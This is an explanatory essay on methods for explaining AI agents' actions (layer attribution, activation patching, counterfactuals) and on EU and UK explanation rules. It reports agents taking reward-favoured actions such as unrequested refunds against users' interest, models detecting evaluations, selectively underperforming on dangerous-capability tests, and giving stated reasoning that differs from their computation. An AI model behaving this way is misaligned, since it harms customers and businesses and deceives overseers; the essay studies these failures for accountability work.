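# What it takes to explain a deployed AI agent's actions: layer attribution, information-flow tracing and counterfactual explanation

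## What there is to explain when an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a context, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is over. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, browse the web and write software. The actions have effects outside the conversation, since an agent can send a message, run code or pay out money. When an action turns out to be wrong or odd, the customer, the engineer who maintains the system, an auditor or a court may need to know why the agent took it.

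Researchers have worked on three kinds of explanation. Layer attribution divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the model that computed it. Information-flow tracing looks for the route a particular piece of the input took to the output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different action. People could require any of these before trusting an agent with real tasks. Whether they should, and whether anyone could meet that requirement now, depends on how much each explains about a working agent. Judging that takes some knowledge of how agents work internally.

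### The agent loop

A language model by itself only continues text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness combines the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the user's message into the text that the model reads. If the model's continuation has the form of a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again.

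Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the model produces an action from the history so far,

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where the $o$'s are observations (the user's request, tool results, retrieved memories) and the $a$'s are everything the model wrote, its reasoning included. The full ordered record of one task is the trajectory. Each action becomes part of the history behind the next one, which causes a good deal of trouble for anyone who wants to explain the later ones.

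A decision point is the moment in a trajectory when the model commits to one action rather than another. A single step often contains several: whether to call a tool or reply in words, which tool to call, and what arguments to give it. Sometimes the choice comes down to a single token, the word or word fragment that models read and write. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters that starts every tool call with a special marker. If the first token of the output is this marker, the model is calling a tool, and if it is ordinary text, the model is answering directly.

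### A refund nobody asked for

Qian and colleagues motivate their method for scoring the passages of an agent's record with an illustrative case, which is not one of their written-up experiments. A customer asks a shop's agent for an update on a delayed parcel. The agent could look up the order, but it issues a refund straight away. Its context contains a memory note that records high satisfaction scores for earlier refunds, and they attribute the refund to that note. Nothing in the log looks like an error, since the tool worked and the customer is pleased, but the shop has refunded a parcel that may still arrive.

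*ANCHOR* (2026) reprints a test prompt in which the operator defines success as a satisfaction score of 90 or higher, followed by a memory log of past successes. One customer complained about a late package, received a refund and gave 100 out of 100. Another only asked about the return policy but also received a refund, and gave 99 with the comment "I... didn't even ask for a refund, but okay, thanks!" *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of tests for harm that builds up through memory, includes a similar risk, in which an agent generalises from refunding customers for lost packages to refunding customers who signed for their goods.

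Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) also measured this behaviour in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested seven leading models of that year on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a hand-written history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, top models took the action that the history rewarded, against the interest of the user or the business. Without the history, none of the seven did so in any case. Telling the models to treat the history as a reference and decide independently lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, so careless prompting does not fully explain the effect.

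### How a transformer arrives at the next token

The model inside an agent is almost always a transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the variant it discusses as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models. A forward pass is one complete computation from the tokens in the context to a prediction of the next token.

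The model first turns every token into a list of numbers, and each list then goes through a stack of layers. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the stack has 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. The heads work in parallel and fetch information from the current position and from earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither replaces the list that it receives; both add to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

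$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

the previous state plus what the attention heads wrote plus what the feed-forward block wrote. This running sum is the residual stream.

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions. In the refund example, the scores for the next token come from the last position in the context, and the memory note may sit thousands of tokens earlier. If the note had any influence, attention heads must have carried information from its positions to the last one, either directly or through positions in between, so in principle there is a route to look for.

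After the model produces each token, the harness adds it to the context and runs the model again, so a tool call of thirty tokens takes thirty forward passes.

### From an action to a number

"The agent issued a refund rather than tracking the order" describes behaviour. To connect that behaviour with layers, researchers need a quantity that the layers compute. They can use the logit, the score the model gives each token $w$ in its vocabulary. The model keeps a fixed list of numbers $u_w$ for every token, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines the logit as the dot product of that list with the last state of the residual stream, $z_w = h^L \cdot u_w$. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities.

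Suppose the agent's two relevant tools have the names `issue_refund` and `track_order`, and the model has reached the point where it must write one of them. The quantity of interest is the difference between the logits of the two opening tokens:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{issue}} - z_{\text{track}} = h^L \cdot (u_{\text{issue}} - u_{\text{track}}).$$

Softmax makes the refund $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as the tracking call. At $\Delta = 0$ the two are equally likely, at $\Delta = 2$ the refund is about seven times likelier, and below zero tracking wins. Because $h^L$ is a sum of everything that the layers wrote at the last position, $\Delta$ is also a sum, with one term for each attention output and each feed-forward output. (A normalisation step just before the scores complicates the split, and analysts usually hold its scale fixed.)

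The difference $\Delta$ is more informative than the action itself. A change to the context that takes $\Delta$ from 5 to 1 removes most of the preference for a refund but will usually leave the refund in place. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of threshold directly in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. As they gradually pushed a model's internal state from one tool towards another, the state changed smoothly, but the tool call switched at a single point.

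The number depends on the alternative, because what favoured a refund over tracking may not be what favoured a refund over handing the customer to a human. The tool names also have to differ at the token being measured. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, four of the tools had names beginning with `get`, among them `get_weather` and `get_news`. The first token did not distinguish these tools, and none of the eight main models ever switched from one to another when the researchers intervened on the scores for that token. If the shop had called its tools `order_refund` and `order_track`, the measurement would have to be made at a later token.

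### Reading and changing activations

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer or component produces on a given input. A component is any part of the model that researchers can alter on its own, such as one attention head. For example, the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token is an activation. Anyone can record and overwrite the activations of an open model, but only the company can do this for a model behind its interface. Activations don't explain anything by themselves, because nobody can interpret 4,096 raw numbers, so the methods below extract something readable from them.

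A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes two probes trained on the same activations, one to predict whether the model needs a tool and one to predict whether it will call one. For the shop, a similar pair could separate "this customer is owed a refund" from "the model is about to issue one". A probe establishes that information is present, but the model may not use that information in its prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap. For example, Wu and colleagues could read the right tool for a request from the model's internal state, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well, so the signal might have reflected only the request's topic.

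Studies using probes also disagree about when a model that reasons in writing makes its choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, decoded tool-calling decisions with high confidence before the model generated any output, in some cases before a single token of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a different kind of model at four points along its reasoning and found that the decision forms late. The tasks differ, so both may be right. However, a probe that appears to detect an early decision may be detecting only what the model is about to write next. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe placed just before an intermediate candidate answer recovered that candidate far more accurately than the eventual answer, although another model and task gave the opposite result.

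A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer list $c$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity. The few non-zero entries are features, and people try to label them by looking at the texts on which they are active. An SAE might show that something like "dissatisfied customer" was active when the agent issued the refund. The label is a human guess, though, and activity is again only a correlation until somebody switches the feature off and watches $\Delta$.

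In steering, researchers intervene by adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's states over two or three requests for each tool, subtracted one tool's average from another's, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the state for a new request. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, while random directions of the same length switched at most three pairs out of 210. Gong and colleagues steered the choice between calling a tool and replying. Their direction raised the average logit of the marker that opens a tool call from 25.11 to 32.50, which would have multiplied the odds of a call by about 1,600 if every other logit had stayed the same. These results show that a direction can control an action, but not yet that the model relied on it in the unmodified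 run. Wu and colleagues found that a direction that merely raises the score of the target tool's name works at least as well as theirs at the last layer, and that theirs did better only in the middle layers.

### Three questions about one refund

Someone who asks "why did the agent do that?" may want to know which parts of the model produced the refund, by what route the memory note reached it, or what change would have prevented it. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

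Even a complete layer attribution may not show which part of the context led to an action. Suppose $\Delta$ was 3 and two attention heads, in layers 20 and 22, account for 2.1 of it. This identifies the heads that wrote "refund" into the residual stream at the last position, but the information they passed on could have come from the memory note, the operator's instruction to maximise satisfaction, or the irritated tone of the message. Wu and colleagues ran a real search of this kind on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and found two heads in the middle of the model with the largest individual effects on the choice of tool. They describe the result as locating components that carry the preference, and they leave open how the model computes it. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) reports a similar limit for a probe, which can predict that a tool call will fail but cannot, without extra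 machinery, indicate which segment of the context the model should have selected.

Knowing the route from the note's tokens through some head in layer 12 to the last position does not tell us whether deleting the note would have stopped the refund. The memory that *ANCHOR* reprints holds two rewarded refunds, and if one were deleted, the other could have the same effect. Or the note might have added 2 to a $\Delta$ of 5, in which case the agent would have paid anyway. Even when an input clearly matters, we may not know which change to it would help. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper with a study of web agents, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues found that the list of available actions contributed to an error but could not determine which property of the list was responsible.

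Conversely, a counterfactual can be very clear and still give no information about layers or routes. Shao and colleagues found that the harmful actions vanished without the memory, but they did so without examining the internals of any model. Outsiders cannot examine the internals of some of those models, such as GPT-5.

A change can alter an agent's action without being anything like a reason for it, which limits counterfactuals as explanations. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered models competing tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In one task where the candidates differed only in tool name, four of the models picked the first-listed tool in 79% to 96% of trials. "The agent would have tracked your parcel if the tracking tool had come first in the list" might be true, and an engineer would want to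 know it, but the customer would rightly not consider it an explanation. Similarly, "the agent would have replied in words if the activation at layer 24 had been different" is true of Gong and colleagues' model, but no shop could act on it. A requirement to supply counterfactuals would therefore have to specify which changes count.

### Why agents are harder than single answers

Most of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from short prompts and one-word answers. Gong and colleagues put the usual length in earlier work at 10 to 30 tokens, short enough for researchers to vary one word and hold the rest fixed. The agent trajectories in their tests ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available. At 10,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position has about 1.3 billion numbers in its residual stream during one pass over the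 context. It is also unclear from a context of that size which words researchers should vary.

The direction that Gong and colleagues extracted from short coding prompts still worked inside these long trajectories, but less well. In the trajectories, subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, compared with all of them on the original prompts, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of turns where the agent would otherwise have replied in text. A random direction had almost no effect.

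A harder problem is that an agent's actions change its next input. Many of the standard experiments compare two runs on nearly identical text. Aghzal and colleagues point out that agents don't provide such stable pairs, because after every step the context has grown and the environment has changed. If the shop's agent had tracked the parcel instead of issuing a refund, it would have read a delivery date, the customer would have replied differently, and within two messages the conversations would have had little in common. One can compare refunding with tracking at the moment of choice, but for an action ten steps later, it is unclear what the matching run would be. Aghzal and colleagues add that the same computation in the model can have different outcomes depending on the state of the environment, and these differences can't be detected by examining the model alone.

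The cause of an agent's failure may lie many steps earlier. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) outlines a case in which an agent misperceives something at one step, reasons under the wrong constraint two steps later, selects a tool on that basis at the fourth step and fails at the seventh. An accurate analysis of the seventh step alone can miss the original error. The paper also notes that interpretability tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

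The explanation for the refund may lie outside the conversation. Shao and colleagues let a customer-service agent accumulate memories over 100 simulated interactions and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its behavior abruptly worsened. In the logs between rounds 50 and 60, they found that the agent had granted a refund to an unreasonable customer, who gave it a high rating. They attribute the change to this refund from reading the log of a single run, which is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without memory. But if they are right, even the best possible analysis of the forward pass behind a later refund could trace it only to a note in the context. Explaining why the note was written would require the other customer's trajectory, and explaining how it got into the context would require examining the harness, which has no model layers to inspect.

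## What laws and published proposals ask for

European law has detailed rules on explaining automated decisions, but the strictest probably don't apply to a shop's refunds. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that qualify, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. These rules would cover a bank that used the same kind of agent to assess loan applications. Suppose this agent reads an applicant's file, queries a credit database, retrieves its own notes on earlier borrowers and turns the applicant down. Under the Act, the company that developed the system is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and they have different duties.

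Most of those duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates, according to a note above Article 12 on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

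### Logs, instructions and oversight

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people recognise when the system poses a risk, track its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation at the deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It gives no such list for other uses, so the bank can't tell from the article whether its log must hold the model's full input at each step or only the fact that the agent queried a credit database. The difference matters because nobody can reconstruct an agent's decision point without that input.

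*Article 13* requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system has no such capabilities could arguably omit this item, although the general duty of transparency would still apply.

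*Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Of the requirements in the three articles, this comes closest to addressing a model's internals. A probe might be such a tool, but so might a screen that displays the agent's tool calls. The wording refers to tools that already exist and doesn't oblige anyone to develop new ones. The article also ties the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy, so an agent that refuses loans by itself should need more oversight than one that drafts recommendations.

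### The applicant's right to reasons

*Article 86* gives the applicant a right to obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision affects them significantly and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank might reply that an agent assessed the file and recommended refusal, that a loan officer confirmed it, and that the main grounds were a low income and two missed payments. This reply appears to satisfy the article, which sets no method for checking that the agent's recommendation really depended on those grounds. The bank could have copied them from the agent's written reasoning, which may be unreliable. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations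 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is hard for an applicant who has been given the wrong grounds.

It is unclear when this right begins. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gave 2 August 2026 as the start date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the original date still holds. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. If the bank lost that argument, it would have to give the applicant reasons for a decision before it had any duty under Article 12 to log it.

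The applicant may also have an older right under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that affect them significantly. Article 15 is aimed at decisions made without real human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a deployer makes based on a system's output, so a loan officer's sign-off is less likely to remove the applicant's right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, before the Act's adoption concedes that Article 86 adds questionable value if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which White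 & Case described in July 2026 as still under negotiation.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful information" in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data by the company that assessed her credit. A complex formula or algorithm would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

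This is the closest EU law comes to requiring counterfactual explanation, though the Court offered it as one possible way to comply. The Court also partly specified which changes count, since it had in mind changes to the person's own data. Varying that data makes sense for a credit score, but it could miss the cause of an agent's decision entirely. If the bank's agent turned the applicant down because of a note about a different borrower, varying her income and payment history would not reveal the note.

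Under the Court's reasoning, a table of attention heads and their contributions to the refusal would probably be an inadequate explanation for the applicant, for the same reason that a formula is. Layers, model components and counterfactuals do not appear in Articles 12, 13, 14 or 86, or in the GDPR's phrase about the logic involved, so a company could apparently satisfy all five provisions without attributing a decision to any layer.

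### British guidance with a list of tools

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is much more specific about methods, but its guidance is not itself law. In September 2025, the guidance had a checklist for organisations that use "black box" models, a category in which the ICO places neural networks. One item is that the organisation has included counterfactual tools "to explore alternative possibilities and actionable recourse for individual cases". Other items cover a visualisation of how the model works and an account of which variables mattered.

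The guidance also describes internal explanations, which break a neural network down into features, layers and parameters that people can analyse. Its tools for explaining individual decisions include layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of layer attribution that starts from the output score and passes shares of it back through the layers to the inputs. The ICO lists this method as one option among many, and warns that such tools are often imperfect approximations that may mislead people who rely on them too heavily.

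Most of the advice fits credit scoring better than agents. The ICO tells organisations to ask whether the model's inputs include features a person could change, presumably such as the size of the loan. An agent reads a long text, which has no fixed list of features to vary. The guidance also recommends avoiding black-box systems where the data concern people's social or demographic characteristics, which would be a reason not to use a language model to decide loans.

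### Proposals for a minimum

Researchers have gone further than legislators in trying to define a minimum. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023), Vijayaraghavan and Badea proposed the idea of a minimum level of interpretability and recommended levels for different types of agent that make moral decisions. Their minimum concerns how well people understand the agent itself, because they value interpretability for revealing an agent's internal reasoning and helping people correct its errors. Two proposals from 2026 instead concern the records and institutions around an agent.

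Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a file that the system would produce for each decision. It contains:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decision points and the alternatives that the agent rejected;
- references to the evidence the agent retrieved, with hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes);
- the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call;
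- any safety rules that the run triggered, and any disparities between groups of people;
- cryptographic signatures and timestamps;
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps.

The proposal also describes a gate that every decision must pass before release. The software assembles the packet and blocks the decision if a signature is missing or a hash does not match the trace. It also blocks the decision if agreement between the agent's actions and its plan falls below a threshold $\tau$, or if the disparity between groups exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. A blocked decision goes to a human, and the system rolls it back. The proposal gives no values for $\tau$ or $\epsilon$, and it acknowledges that the scheme has not been tested on a deployed system or with users.

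For the shop's refund, this packet would be a real improvement on an ordinary log. An investigator could see that the agent retrieved the memory note, then called the refund tool, and perhaps that it had considered tracking the parcel. But the investigator could not tell from the packet whether the note affected the agent's decision. The list of rejected alternatives presumably comes from the agent's written plan, and the agreement check only compares that plan with what the agent did. An agent that planned a refund for a bad reason and then issued it would pass. The refund is also itself a tool call, so unless the gate runs before that call, the shop will have paid the refund by the time the software checks the packet.

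Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which applies to a deployment in a particular field rather than to single decisions. It has six components. The first is the share of real use that falls within the authorised purpose, and the second is whether someone can check the outputs. The others are monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to obtain reasons and appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system when it crosses thresholds set in advance. Each component $v_i$ of a deployment $d$ gets a 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and otherwise a 0. The overall result is the lowest of the six,

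$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d),$$

so a single missing component that the field requires is enough to withhold authorisation. An excellent monitoring plan does not make up for the lack of an appeal. Passing doesn't oblige anyone to approve the system either; it only allows them to consider it.

Under this standard, internal evidence can support the case for a deployment, but none of the six components requires it. The standard covers reasons only in the appeal process, where it suggests measuring response times and outcomes, not whether the reasons were true. The bank could therefore score six out of six while giving every rejected applicant a plausible but wrong explanation. Konrad and colleagues do not claim to have validated the standard as a universal score.

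| Text | Status | Record | Reason | Counterfactual | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applies from December 2027 (Annex III) | Event logs | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, same date | Instructions for reading logs | Information for interpreting outputs | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, same date | No | Ability to interpret outputs | No | Not required; overseers consider available tools |
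| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, starting date open to argument | No | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | Law, applies now | No | Yes | One possible way to comply | No |
| UK guidance | Not binding | Model choices and updates | Yes | Yes, where suitable | Optional |
| Minimal Explanation Packet | Proposal | Detailed, for each decision | Plan summary | Rejected alternatives only | No |
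| Verification Coverage | Proposal | Evidence of monitoring and accountability | Through appeals | No | Optional |

### Should anyone require internal evidence?

The case for requiring internal evidence starts from the weakness of the other kinds. A log doesn't show which of the many things in a long context caused an action. The agent's own account could narrow them down, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists stated reasoning that does not reflect the actual computation among the failures of agents. Good behaviour on tests is weaker evidence if a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Konrad and colleagues, who oppose making internal evidence the deciding condition, cite work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use almost as well as people could. It scored 0.83 and people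 scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also cite evidence that developers can prompt or train models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model's internal state is one of the few other places to look.

Raza and colleagues accept part of this argument. When an explanation's faithfulness matters a great deal, they want the agent's written reasons checked against evidence from activations and verifiable logs. But they leave activations out of the packet. Their table of what each audience needs gives probe outputs to developers and signed records to auditors.

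The best opposing argument is that accountability is mostly about people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and breakdowns in human oversight, and nothing it finds missing from the logs concerns the model's activations. In the refund case, people at the shop told the agent to maximise satisfaction scores, allowed it to write its own memory and let it pay out money without approval. The shop could change any of these decisions quickly, but even a perfect account of the model's forward pass would not identify who made them.

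Konrad and colleagues also argue from how societies treat human experts. A hospital relies on a surgeon's training, examinations and results, not on a theory of her brain, and a regulator can withdraw her licence. They also point out that competence in one task is weak evidence of competence in the next. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one outside its abilities. Even if the bank understood a model's mechanisms in general, it would not know whether to trust the model with this particular loan process. Regulators often lack much more basic evidence. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective study of performance after release.

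The surgeon comparison is limited because a hospital can question a surgeon and knows a good deal from experience about how people make mistakes, but has much less experience with language models. Konrad and colleagues also cite a study by Basu and colleagues, which found, in a clinical setting, a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards detectable from a model's internal representations and those that showed in its output. They take this to mean that understanding may not translate into action. That is a fair reading, but the result also means that the representations held information about hazards that an auditor who read only the outputs would have missed.

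Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object on different grounds. They are philosophers of science writing about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they don't discuss regulation. They argue that researchers cannot tell what an internal state does until they have studied the system's behaviour in many settings. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements appeared to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but it failed when other researchers tried it on negated statements.

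For the bank, this means that anyone who claims to have found a "distrust of self-employed applicants" in the agent's activations should first show that the agent treats such applicants differently, and under what conditions. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the instructions, the wording of requests, the tools and the contents of the context, among other things. They still think mechanisms are worth studying. Their argument is about which evidence should guide the search, so a regulator could accept it and still require internal evidence in some cases. They also raise the possibility that a system changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being observed, which is when behavioural evidence alone is least trustworthy.

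The two positions are therefore closer than the phrase "open-box fallacy" suggests. Konrad and colleagues count internal evidence as one of four useful kinds, and Raza and colleagues build their packet around logs. They would still disagree about a case in which the record fits two explanations. Suppose the bank's log shows both the applicant's missed payments and the note about another borrower, and the agent refuses the loan whenever either one is in its context. The log cannot show which of them the agent relied on, and neither can removing them one at a time. This may not matter for the loan decision, because the missed payments were enough for a refusal. But it matters a good deal to someone who must decide whether to keep trusting the agent with other people's applications, and internal evidence might be the only kind that could distinguish the two explanations.

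## Theory: dividing responsibility for an action among layers

The bank's log did not show whether the agent had refused a loan because of the missed payments or because of a note about another borrower. To find out by examining the model's internals, an investigator needs to calculate how much each layer or component contributed to the decision. Researchers have several exactly defined measures of this, but they can give completely different results for the same action.

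### The measures and what they cost

All of them can use $\Delta$, the difference between the logits for `issue_refund` and `track_order`.

Direct logit attribution is the cheapest. It uses the fact that $\Delta$ is a sum with one term per component. If component $c$ wrote the list of numbers $o_c$ at the last position, its share is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = o_c \cdot (u_{\text{issue}} - u_{\text{track}}).$$

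A single forward pass gives this number for every component. The numbers add up to $\Delta$ if we give the token's initial embedding its own term and hold the normalisation scale fixed. But the measure counts only what a component wrote at the last position. A head in layer 12 that moved information from the memory note to an intermediate position gets zero, even if the refund depended on it.

Ablation does capture such indirect effects. Researchers remove a component's output, let the later layers run as usual and record the change, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{without } c}$. They can replace the output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both replacements can remove several kinds of information at once.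 When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the information that the text is in English and concerns a location. Ablation may spoil the answer by removing any of this information.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a second prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and the third repeats it with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda note that copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model stores the language.

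Denoising copies an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that doesn't, to see whether this restores the behaviour. Noising copies the other way, to see whether this breaks it. People often describe denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity, but a component can pass the denoising test without being sufficient in the stricter sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", shows the difference. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its saved value already reflects the head's output, but the neuron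 could not have produced the answer by itself.

Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the results with gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two saved activations by the rate at which $\Delta$ responds to a small change in that activation:

$$\mathrm{AtP}(c) = (a_c^{\text{with}} - a_c^{\text{without}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a_c}.$$

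One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate is exact if $\Delta$ changes linearly with the activation, but can be badly wrong if the response flattens out. A variant based on integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient at $m$ points along the path between the two activations. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, explains the original method for input tokens, where the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the chosen baseline, a property called completeness.

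The table gives the number of passes needed to cover $n$ components at one decision point. The last column assumes a model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 1,056 components.

| Measure | Passes for $n$ components | For 1,056 components |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Ablation | $n + 1$ forward | 1,057 forward |
| Activation patching | $n + 2$ forward | 1,058 forward |
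| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | $m + 2$ forward, $m$ backward | 12 forward, 10 backward, if $m = 10$ |

A thousand passes over a ten-word prompt take little time. But an agent's context may be 10,000 tokens long, and patching each component at each position separately would require more than ten million passes over it.

### The refund in numbers

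The numbers in this example are invented. With the memory note in its context, the shop's agent has $\Delta = +2.0$ and issues the refund. Without the note, $\Delta = -1.0$ and the agent tracks the parcel, so the note's total effect is 3.0. Researchers now run the model without the note, but overwrite the residual stream at the last position after layer 20 with its value from the run with the note. This gives $\Delta = +1.1$, and the restored share is

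$$\frac{1.1 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.1}{3.0} = 0.70.$$

The patch result shows that, by layer 20, enough of the note's influence had reached the last position to reproduce 70% of its effect. It does not show that layer 20 is 70% responsible for the refund, because the residual stream after layer 20 contains everything that the first twenty layers added at that position. The same patch after layer 25 might restore 0.90, and after the final layer it must restore 1.00, so the shares for successive layers would add up to far more than one. To measure layer 20's own contribution, the researchers would have to copy only what that layer added.

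The share also depends on the choice of metric, even for the same experiment. If the two tools have almost all the probability between them, the probability of a refund is 0.88 with the note, 0.27 without it and 0.75 after the patch, so the restored share is 0.79. If the metric is which tool the agent calls, the restored share is 1, because the agent issues the refund after the patch.

### When either of two heads is enough

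Suppose instead that two heads, A and B, carry the note's influence, and that either one alone can bring $\Delta$ to $+2.0$. Ablating just one of them changes nothing because the other still works, but ablating both lowers the score by 3.0. An investigator who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither head matters. Denoising overstates the effect instead. Restoring either head in the run without the note brings back the full 3.0, so the two heads together get credit for 6.0, twice the actual effect.

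This is the bank's problem again, inside the model, and moving from the log to the activations does not automatically get rid of it.

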